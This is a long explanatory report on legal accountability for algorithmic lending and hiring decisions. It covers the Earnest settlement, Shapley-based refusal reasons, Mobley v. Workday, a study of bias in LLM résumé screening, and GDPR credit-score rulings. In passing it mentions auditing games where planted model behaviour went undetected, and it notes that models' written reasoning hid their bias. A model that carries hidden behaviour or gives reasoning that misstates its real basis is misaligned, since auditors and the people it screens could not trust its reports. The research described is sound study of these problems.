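Until September 2017, the score for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often borrowers from a particular college default. Suppose two applicants have the same income, debts and payment history, but the default rate is 3 per cent at one's college and 12 per cent at the other's. The second applicant would score lower because more borrowers from that college had defaulted. The office alleged that the input affected approvals and loan terms, and that it was more likely to disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. It did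 not publish how large the difference was.

Earnest's staff chose the model's inputs and weights themselves, including the weight on the Cohort Default Rate, as a hypothesis about what predicts default. The model did not learn that weight, although the office described this as a problem with an AI model. Staff could read the weight at any time, but it would not have shown them which applicants had attended the colleges with high default rates.

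Earnest's later model, for new student loans, may have learned its rules from the habits of underwriters, the employees who assess applications. Until 2018, underwriters could override the score. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, regardless of the score. Employees discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages, and some applicants with similar finances got different results. The office alleged that Earnest then designed the new model, at least in part, to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions.

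A model trained this way predicts what the underwriters would have decided, and those decisions may not match who would repay. Removing the college's default rate might not solve the problem, because other inputs, such as the college's rank, could act as proxies for it.

Until June 2023, Earnest also refused applicants without at least a green card before considering whether they could repay. The office alleged only that this risked unequal outcomes by national origin, a weaker claim than the one it made about the Cohort Default Rate.

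According to the office, Earnest did not test its models or the effect of particular inputs for disparate impact, and did not test its underwriters' decisions for fair lending problems. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion was fair, but the compliance officer never received any.

### What a test would have measured

Disparate impact entered American law through employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance.

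A lender can apply the same reasoning to a model. The table shows invented results for 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants.

| Version of the model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approved borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the college's default rate | 600 | 420 | 4.0% |
| Without it | 590 | 500 | 4.1% |

The approval rate for Black applicants is 70 per cent of the rate for white applicants when the model uses the input. The lender can defend this gap by arguing that the input helps predict repayment. The challenger can then point to an alternative that serves the lender's purpose about as well and does less harm. Removing the input raises the ratio to 85 per cent and the default rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and someone still has to judge whether that increase in defaults is small enough.

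The test also depends on estimates. The lender has repayment records only for people it accepted, so it has to estimate how many of the newly approved applicants would default. The pneumonia researchers had a similar gap, since they had no records of patients treated at home. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so testers usually estimate it from surnames and addresses, which introduces more error.

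### What a refused applicant must be told

An applicant whom Earnest turned down could not have run this test but had a right to know the reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now writes the detailed rules under it, called Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored.

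The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied this duty to complex models. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, a letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender saw profession as a guide to income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops would probably have to name the type of shop, since "purchasing history" is too vague. A lender may not tick the nearest reason on a standard form when the real one is missing, but it does not have to explain why a factor matters.

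The attorney general alleged that Earnest's employees, when they refused an application by hand, picked the nearest reason from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational inputs that had lowered applicants' scores. At some point Earnest introduced a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how the lending model had reached its result.

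The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed refusals based on complex algorithms, and the agency said that using such models does not excuse a lender from giving reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The agency called that round of withdrawals "not necessarily final", according to Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdraws 67 interpretive rules, policy statements* (2025).

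The duty remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars only interpreted those texts and could not add requirements. The Massachusetts settlement came two months after the withdrawal and relied directly on the Act and the regulation. Lenders have lost the worked examples in the circulars, and they can no longer expect the agency to enforce that reading.

### How lenders derive reasons from a score

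The lender in the first section could take its reasons directly from its model's weights. In a model made of hundreds of trees, an input has no fixed weight, so lenders often use Shapley attribution instead. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the underlying method in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. For a credit score, the inputs take the place of the players.

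Suppose a model uses two inputs, A for the length of an applicant's credit history and B for their existing debt, and gives the applicant a score of 30. The lender compares the applicant with a group of other people, whose average score is v(∅). Then v(A) is the average score when the model uses the applicant's value for A and the group's values for B, and v(B) is the average when it uses the applicant's value for B and the group's values for A. When the model uses both of the applicant's values, the score is v(A,B), which is 30.

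Let v(∅) = 60, v(A) = 50 and v(B) = 55. The effect of A depends on whether the lender adds it before or after B:

A added first: v(A) − v(∅) = 50 − 60 = −10

A added second: v(A,B) − v(B) = 30 − 55 = −25

The attribution for A is the average of the two, −17.5. For B, the effects are −5 and −20, which average −12.5. The two attributions add up to the whole 30-point difference between the applicant and the group. The letter would list credit history as the main reason.

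With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order:

attribution of input i = average of [v(inputs before i, and i) − v(inputs before i)]

Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so software usually takes a sample or exploits the structure of the model.

The result also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the 60 was the average among applicants who had just passed, and the lender now uses the average among all applicants.

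| Comparison group | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 60 | 50 | 55 | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| All applicants | 50 | 48 | 38 | −5 | −15 |

The main reason is now debt, although the applicant, the model and the score have not changed. Both calculations are correct. One explains why this person scored lower than someone who barely passed, and the other explains why they scored lower than the average applicant.

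Regulation B does not require a particular comparison. Under its official commentary on scoring systems, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with those of people at or slightly above the passing score, or with those of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. A lender could therefore defend either letter. With a readable additive model without pairs of inputs, the order would not matter, but the attributions would still depend on the comparison group.

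Even when the main reason given for a refusal is accurate, fixing it may not get the applicant approved. If the pass mark is 58, replacing only the applicant's credit history with the histories of people who just passed gives an average score of 55, still a refusal. The method also scores combinations of inputs that may not occur in real life, a problem the journalists also had when they gave everyone in Rotterdam's data the same profile. Applicants cannot tell from the method's reasons, or from the refusal letters in the first section, whether an input counts against one group more often than another.

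### When ignorance protects the developer

If the law punishes only developers that know about a harm, testing can leave a developer worse off. Suppose a test costs a lender $50,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing an unlawful disparity, which would cost $300,000 to fix. If the lender doesn't fix the disparity, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will prove it in court and win $2 million.

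Cost of testing: 50,000 + 0.2 × 300,000 = $110,000

Cost of not testing, if liability does not depend on knowledge: 0.2 × 0.3 × 2,000,000 = $120,000

Cost of not testing, if liability requires knowledge: $0

Removing the knowledge requirement makes testing cheaper than not testing, but only slightly. If the chance of being caught fell from 30 to 25 per cent, not testing would cost $100,000 and would again be the cheaper choice. The chance may well be low in lending, because each applicant sees only their own decision.

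Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), where a Global-Tech subsidiary had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. The subsidiary bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings, and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so recklessness and negligence are not enough.

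This standard would probably cover a manager who cancelled a test after being warned about a biased model, but it would not cover a lender that had never thought about testing. Earnest's internal messages might have helped show that staff suspected bias in the underwriters' decisions, but the attorney general did not allege that anyone took deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

In negligence law, the standard is instead what a reasonably careful company would have done. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In the example, testing and any repair cost $110,000 on average. If an undetected disparity would cost applicants $1 million, the expected harm is 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $200,000, so a careful lender would test. The lender could still be negligent even if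 its competitors don't test either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand rejected a similar defence after tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

For each group of allegations, the attorney general's office alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unlawful, wording that also covers carelessness. Under Massachusetts consumer law, a court can add a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation when a company meets that standard, so a company cannot avoid the penalty merely by failing to look. The office had some basis for the claim about the Cohort Default Rate. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the firm Paul Hastings, observe in *Disparate Impact Lives* that federal agencies and private plaintiffs had long raised this input as a risk and that lenders had changed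 their practices in response.

Ignorance is even less of a defense under disparate-impact law, because the claim doesn't depend on what the lender knew or intended. But the claimant has to show a pattern across many decisions, which is hard to do from outside the company if the lender has never measured it.

### Presumptions in the EU's product liability law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive tries to deal with missing evidence. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

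Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence despite a court order, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant can also obtain a presumption by showing that a defect is likely. Similar rules help claimants prove that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

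A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. EU countries may limit this defence. Because the defence depends on what could have been discovered, a manufacturer that skipped an available test cannot rely on not having known about the defect.

None of this would help someone refused a loan, because the directive does not create liability for discrimination or purely financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. A hospital patient harmed by a model like the one that learned the asthma rule might have a claim against its manufacturer, but a loan applicant in a case like Earnest's would have to rely on other laws.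 The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability, with presumptions for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The 2026 federal rule on credit discrimination

In the United States, federal protection against unintended discrimination in lending has weakened since the Earnest settlement. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued on April 22, 2026, states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The agency argues that the Act lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other discrimination statutes. The previous regulation had relied on the Act's history, in which a Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices and should use *Griggs* as a guide. The Supreme Court has never decided which reading is right.

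The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and lenders are subject to it for now. Two housing and community groups, the statistical analysis firm BLDS and the software company SolasAI had sued over it in May (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

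Financial Services Perspectives (2026) points out that the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws, and that lenders can still be liable under the rule for deliberately using a neutral-looking input as a proxy for race. But if training produces a proxy that nobody chose or noticed, there is no intent to prove. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage lenders still have a federal reason to test their models, while student lenders have much less of one.

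A lender that tests its model, finds the proxy and keeps it may be in a worse position than one that never tested, because the result could be evidence of intent, though not conclusive evidence. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will disadvantage women is different from adopting it for that purpose. Even so, a cautious lawyer might now advise a lender with no mortgage business not to test its model, at least if federal law were the only concern.

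The Massachusetts office had alleged that Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate broke the federal Act and was also an unfair practice under state law. The new rule weakens the federal claim but doesn't remove the state one. New Jersey, by contrast, has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block in September 2026. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

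The objection has some force. A lender that sets different pass marks for different groups to close a gap is treating people differently because of race. If the lender instead drops an input that adds almost nothing to accuracy, as in the invented example, it applies the same model to everyone, although it would have had to look at race to find the problem.

### Tests as evidence against the tester

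Lenders have also long worried that if a test finds a disparity, the report will help anyone who later sues, especially if the lender did little about it. Congress responded in 1996 by making some test results privileged, which means that the other side in a lawsuit generally can't obtain or use them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* limits the privilege to tests that a lender chooses to run. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15* explains that if a test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must also take appropriate corrective action.

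The privilege, which was not designed for models, covers only self-tests that create information the lender could not get from its loan and application files (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Sending in people who pose as applicants would qualify. The Federal Reserve Board (1997), which wrote the regulation at the time, stated that reviews of loan files do not qualify, with or without statistical analysis. Comparing a model's past approvals by race is such a review, so the privilege does not protect the most obvious test for disparate impact. Running invented applicants through the model creates new information and might qualify. But the test must also measure compliance with the Act or Regulation B, and since July 2026 a lender could have trouble arguing that a disparate-impact test does so.

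Many companies instead have their lawyers commission the tests and claim that the results are confidential legal advice. But a company usually cannot keep a report secret and also use it in court to show that it was careful.

Congress could extend the 1996 privilege to statistical tests of models and keep the condition that lenders fix what they find. This would remove one reason not to test, but it would also deprive rejected applicants of the best evidence they could get. Applicants would lose less if the privilege covered only the lender's report and let their own experts examine the underlying loan records. Courts could also hold a failure to test against the developer. California's employment rules already make a company's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim.

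A legal duty to test is the most direct remedy, because it leaves the company no choice. The Massachusetts settlement requires Earnest to test its lending models and knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Tests that a government authority requires are not voluntary, so Earnest could not claim the 1996 privilege for them.

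The settlement also requires Earnest to keep the records that an examiner would need. Earnest must keep a list of its models with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and, if it made a loan, the repayment history. It must also set up a team to oversee its algorithms and let employees report concerns without retaliation. The settlement bans the Cohort Default Rate, college rank and the green-card rule. Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending and can check every reason in every refusal letter. This goes further than the weaker of Rudin's two proposals, which would still allow uninterpretable models.

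Earnest had to review its compliance within 180 days, correct any problems within another 90, and report to the attorney general within 60 days after that, then annually for three years. The attorney general's office can also demand the raw data on Massachusetts customers. These powers make the office a forum in Bovens's sense, because it can question the company and go to court if Earnest breaks the agreement.

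The settlement does not specify how large a disparity Earnest may leave in place, or how much accuracy it must give up to reduce one. The office can spend the $2.5 million on consumers but does not have to. The office also agreed not to disclose Earnest's confidential information, and the settlement does not require the company to show its test results to applicants it rejects.

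## Workday's hiring software and the split between maker and user

Earnest was accused over models it had built and used itself, so the attorney general had one company to question. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, one company developed the software and others used it. Workday sells recruitment software to employers and says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He sued Workday, not the employers that turned him down. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

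### The ruling that a software maker can be an agent

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting any of them. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person read the application.

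Mobley filed the case in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in January 2024 but let him file a more detailed one, according to Clearinghouse's online record, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Federal laws against job discrimination cover employers and employment agencies, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Lin ruled that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. By contrast, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product has no part in deciding whom to hire.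 Workday's tools allegedly recommend some applicants and reject others, and Judge Lin saw no reason in the law to treat software that does this differently from a person who does.

Judge Lin dismissed three other claims. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. He also had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, though he may ask to restore that claim if evidence emerges. His third claim, under California law, was that Workday helped employers discriminate. He had not alleged that any particular employer had discriminated, but Judge Lin let him rewrite the claim. He could proceed with his disparate impact claim, which does not require intent.

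At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case. The judge therefore ruled that a developer can be liable as an agent, but did not decide whether Workday is liable. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Judge Lin let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes a tool called Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application and rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday said that it does not recommend or screen out anyone, and that its software cannot reject an applicant without the employer's participation. Judge Lin replied that software can take part in a decision without making it alone. A recruiter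 who opens only the applications rated "strong" in effect rejects the rest on the basis of the software's rating.

The judge reasoned that everyone in the group could use the same evidence to try to prove the central claim, that the tools put older applicants at a disadvantage. The standard of proof was low, and the main effect of the order was that people would be told about the case. In July 2025 she expanded the group to include applicants scored by the AI features of HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before.

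More than 15,000 people have joined the case. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject those classes and break up the age group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed tools on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. It also says there is no evidence that any tool scored the great majority of the 15,000. Judge Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

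Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable objection to treating repeated rejections, including Mobley's, as proof. But it is weak evidence that the tools are fair, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing anyway. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews at each employer before and after it switched the tool on.

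Two rulings in the summer of 2026 went against Workday. Law360's case-tracking page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, records that in June Judge Lin let claims under California law continue. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

### Who holds the evidence

The plaintiffs have had trouble getting any of the information they need to measure a disparity: who applied, how the tools scored each applicant, which groups the applicants belonged to and what the employers then did.

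In 2025 the plaintiffs asked Workday for the data on group membership that it had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles evidence disputes in the case, accepted this in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). The plaintiffs also asked for the bias tests, but in May 2026 Beeler ruled that the test data were confidential legal advice, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. Workday states in a fact sheet that it tests for bias, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, but the judge held that mentioning the tests outside court did not oblige Workday to reveal them.

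So the public can know that Workday tested its tools without knowing what it found. Workday's two answers may be consistent, because a tester with no record of people's race can estimate it from their names, as lenders do. But the plaintiffs cannot check how Workday did its testing.

Judge Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants. Workday's contracts allow it to release a customer's data under a court order, but she held that this did not give it a right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. She did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the federal government, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring and the reports could show what it knew about disparities. The standard report counts employees by race and sex, but not by age.

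The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the shortage. In her *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin found strong signs that they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. Workday had given them a customer list in October 2025, but by January they had not demanded records from any customer. According to Workday, the data they have since obtained contain no ages, and their expert did not analyse age. The expert could perhaps have estimated ages from graduation dates, since Mobley's résumé lists his graduation year as 1995.

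### What each company can see

An employer is liable for disparate impact even if it did not know about it, so it has a reason to check its results. It may have too few applicants to learn much. Suppose 100 people under 40 and 100 people over 40 apply to one employer, and the tool rates 20 of the younger group and 16 of the older group as strong. The usual test divides the gap by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

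z = (0.20 − 0.16) / √(0.18 × 0.82 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.74

Here 0.18 is the share of all 200 applicants rated strong. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would still appear about 46 per cent of the time. But if 100 employers had the same results and someone combined them, z would be 7.4, and chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The developer is the obvious party to combine the results, since all the employers use its software. It would need the employers' permission and the applicants' ages, and it would still have to rule out other causes, such as older people applying for more competitive jobs.

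Judge Lin gave Workday's lawyer an extreme hypothetical in which a developer sells a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who went to a historically Black college, but the employers using it do not know. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Judge Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for it unless the developer was liable as an agent. The employers could still face disparate-impact claims, but each applicant would have to discover the pattern from outside and prove it against one employer at a time.

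The problem also arises under EU law. Piernot and Ana Jankov observe in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with a duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or the cut-offs that produced a particular result.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what they do. The argument runs roughly like this:

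1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to act on that knowledge.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control because it sets the machine's rules. The user takes over responsibility by operating the machine as the maker intended.
3. A learning machine forms its own rules from data and may change them while in use, so neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.
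4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be fairly held responsible.
5. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

The Workday Assessment Connector, as Mobley describes it, fits the third step well. He alleges that it can detect that an employer disfavours a certain group and start recommending fewer people from that group. If so, the rule would change after the sale without either company choosing it. Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence for this.

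The usual reply is that people can be blamed for an earlier choice even if nobody could predict a particular output. A drunk driver who is unable to steer is still to blame for choosing to drive. Similarly, a company could have avoided selling or relying on a system it had not examined. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) takes a related view, giving a share of responsibility to each person who chooses what a model optimises, what data it learns from, where it is used or whether anyone monitors it. Each share depends on how specific the person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

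The reply works well against the fourth step when the harm is a disparity between groups. Workday may be unable to predict how its software will rate one applicant, but it can measure how the software rates thousands of older and younger applicants. Workday ran bias tests, so it evidently thought some measurement was possible. An employer that switched on a tool could have asked for the test results or tracked who got interviews afterwards.

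It works less well at dividing the blame. Hilbert cites Mobley's case as one in which a court held a company liable for using AI to screen applicants, but no court has held anyone liable in the case, and Workday is a defendant because it made the software that others used. The dispute is about whose choices count. Workday says the employers chose to use the tools and made every decision, while an employer could say that it bought a product whose maker advertised bias testing. Hilbert acknowledges that when many parties build a system, existing law does not settle what share of the liability each owes.

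The philosophical reply also covers only what an examination would have found. In the auditing games described earlier, careful auditors often missed behaviour that researchers had planted. If Workday tested its tools properly and missed a real disparity, it would be hard to call the company careless, but rejected applicants would still have lost the same jobs. Disparate-impact law deals with this better than the reply does, because it does not require fault.

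### What an examination can find in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested how language models screen résumés. They gave models the same résumés with names that suggested different races and genders, and compared how often the models recommended an interview. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several whose weights are public.

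Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions stopped working when they made the prompts more like a real employer's by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a hiring constraint such as accepting only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

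The models also showed bias when the only clue was something like the college a candidate had attended. Mobley's degree from Morehouse is that kind of clue. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so an employer that checked only that reasoning would have missed the problem.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal activity. They used a small artificial dataset to find a direction in that activity that tracked race, and another that tracked gender. While a model read a résumé, they moved its activity along each direction to a neutral midpoint:

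h′ = h − (h · u − m) u

Here h is the activity, written as a long list of numbers, and u is the direction, with length 1. The product h · u measures how far the activity lies along u, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on that measure. If those averages were 3 and −1, m would be 1, and the edit would move every résumé to 1 along u. The rest of h stays the same. The edit reduced the gap in interview rates to under 2.5 percentage points in every case and under 1 in most, and the models kept most of their general ability.

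These results are not evidence for Mobley's claims. The bias ran in the opposite direction from the one he alleges, the study did not test for age, and Workday's tools may work differently from a general language model. But the results show how the split between developer and deployer can hide a bias. A developer that tested its model with a bare prompt would have found little, because the bias depended on details that each employer adds. An employer could find the bias by running matched résumés through its own set-up, but would need access to the model's internals to make the edit. Karvonen and Marks could edit only the models with public weights. With a commercial model, the employer would have to report the problem and rely on the developer to fix it.

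### Rules that divide the work

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's rules on job discrimination, issued regulations on automated hiring that took effect on October 1, 2025. The regulations say that anyone who carries out a traditional employer's function on an employer's behalf, such as screening applicants, is an agent, even if they use an automated system to do it. This is close to Judge Lin's reading of federal law. Employers must also keep data from automated decisions for four years, which would help with disputes like the one Judge Beeler had to settle.

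The regulations make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in discrimination claims, though they do not require anyone to test. The quality of the tests, how recent they were, what they found and how the company responded are relevant too. Keeping tests confidential has worked for Workday so far, but under these rules a company that does this may give up its best defence.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act originally went further. It would have required developers to tell deployers how they had evaluated a system and what its risks were. Most deployers would have had to assess the system's impact regularly, and both developers and deployers would have had to tell the attorney general if they learned that it had discriminated. Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators delayed the Act to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from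 January 1, 2027.

The new law drops the impact assessments and the general duty to guard against discrimination by algorithms. Developers must still give deployers documentation about a system's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system. If it contributes to a rejection, they must explain its role to the person rejected, who can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. A rejected applicant in Colorado will learn more than Mobley did. But an employer that reads the documentation may still not find out whether the tool favours younger people, and the reason to check will have to come from ordinary discrimination law.

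In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued another hiring software company, Eightfold AI, on grounds other than bias. They allege that, without applicants' knowledge, Eightfold compiles information about them and rates them from 0 to 5 on how well they suit a job. They argue that these ratings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a federal law that also covers background checks for employers. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that applicants submit or its customers provide.

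If the applicants are right, a law more than 50 years old already gives separate duties to the software maker and the employer. The company that compiles a report must let people see what is in their file and must investigate errors they point out. The employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report, and must provide a copy before turning the applicant down because of it. Applicants would not have to prove that the tool is biased, so they would not need data on thousands of other people. Eightfold could reply, much as Workday did, that it only supplies software that employers use to process their own applications.

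However, the Act would not reveal how the model works. A reporting company does not have to disclose "risk scores or any other predictors" when someone asks for their file, so an applicant might see the score only if it appeared in the employer's copy of the report.

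## Credit scores in Europe and what a refused applicant must be told

Unlike the American law behind the Eightfold lawsuit, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since 2018 given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The main rulings on what this means concern the credit scores that banks, phone companies and landlords get from credit bureaus to judge whether someone will pay.

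### The dispute over a right to explanation

This right is in Article 15 of the GDPR, but it depends largely on Article 22. Article 22 covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. A company may make such decisions only in limited circumstances, such as when the person has explicitly consented. It must then generally let the person ask for human review, give their view and contest the decision.

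Neither article mentions an explanation of the decision. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the regulation's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people therefore had a right to learn how a system worked in general, but not the reasons for a decision against them. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is not meaningful unless it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

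Judges and their advisers disagreed too about what applicants should be told. Górski (2026) reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an appeals court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only aggregate weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases. An Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, thought applicants should also get the reasons for their own result. The two kinds of disclosure differ little for the lender in the first section, because each input has a fixed weight. In a more complicated model, income might carry half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case.

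### When a score is itself a decision

Credit bureaus also defended themselves by saying that they made no decisions. A bank would refer a rejected applicant to the bureau, which would answer that it only supplied a probability and the bank decided. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this "organised irresponsibility". Workday's defence, that employers make every hiring decision, is similar.

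A woman in Germany challenged the bureaus' position after a lender refused her a loan. She had asked SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, how it calculated her score, but still could not understand the calculation. According to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, the data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act because it thought SCHUFA had told her as much as the law required. She contested that decision in an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

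In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The bureau must then explain the score. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, applicants could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which usually did not have one.

But the bureau's duty now depends on what another company did with the score, which an applicant may not be able to find out. In Austria, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the bureau to explain it. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by instalments or after delivery. A lower court ruled that this possibility entitled him to an explanation. The bureau's lawyers asked whether it was enough that a score might have contributed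 to a decision "somehow, somewhere, sometime". Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned the ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had based a decision about the man on the score.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

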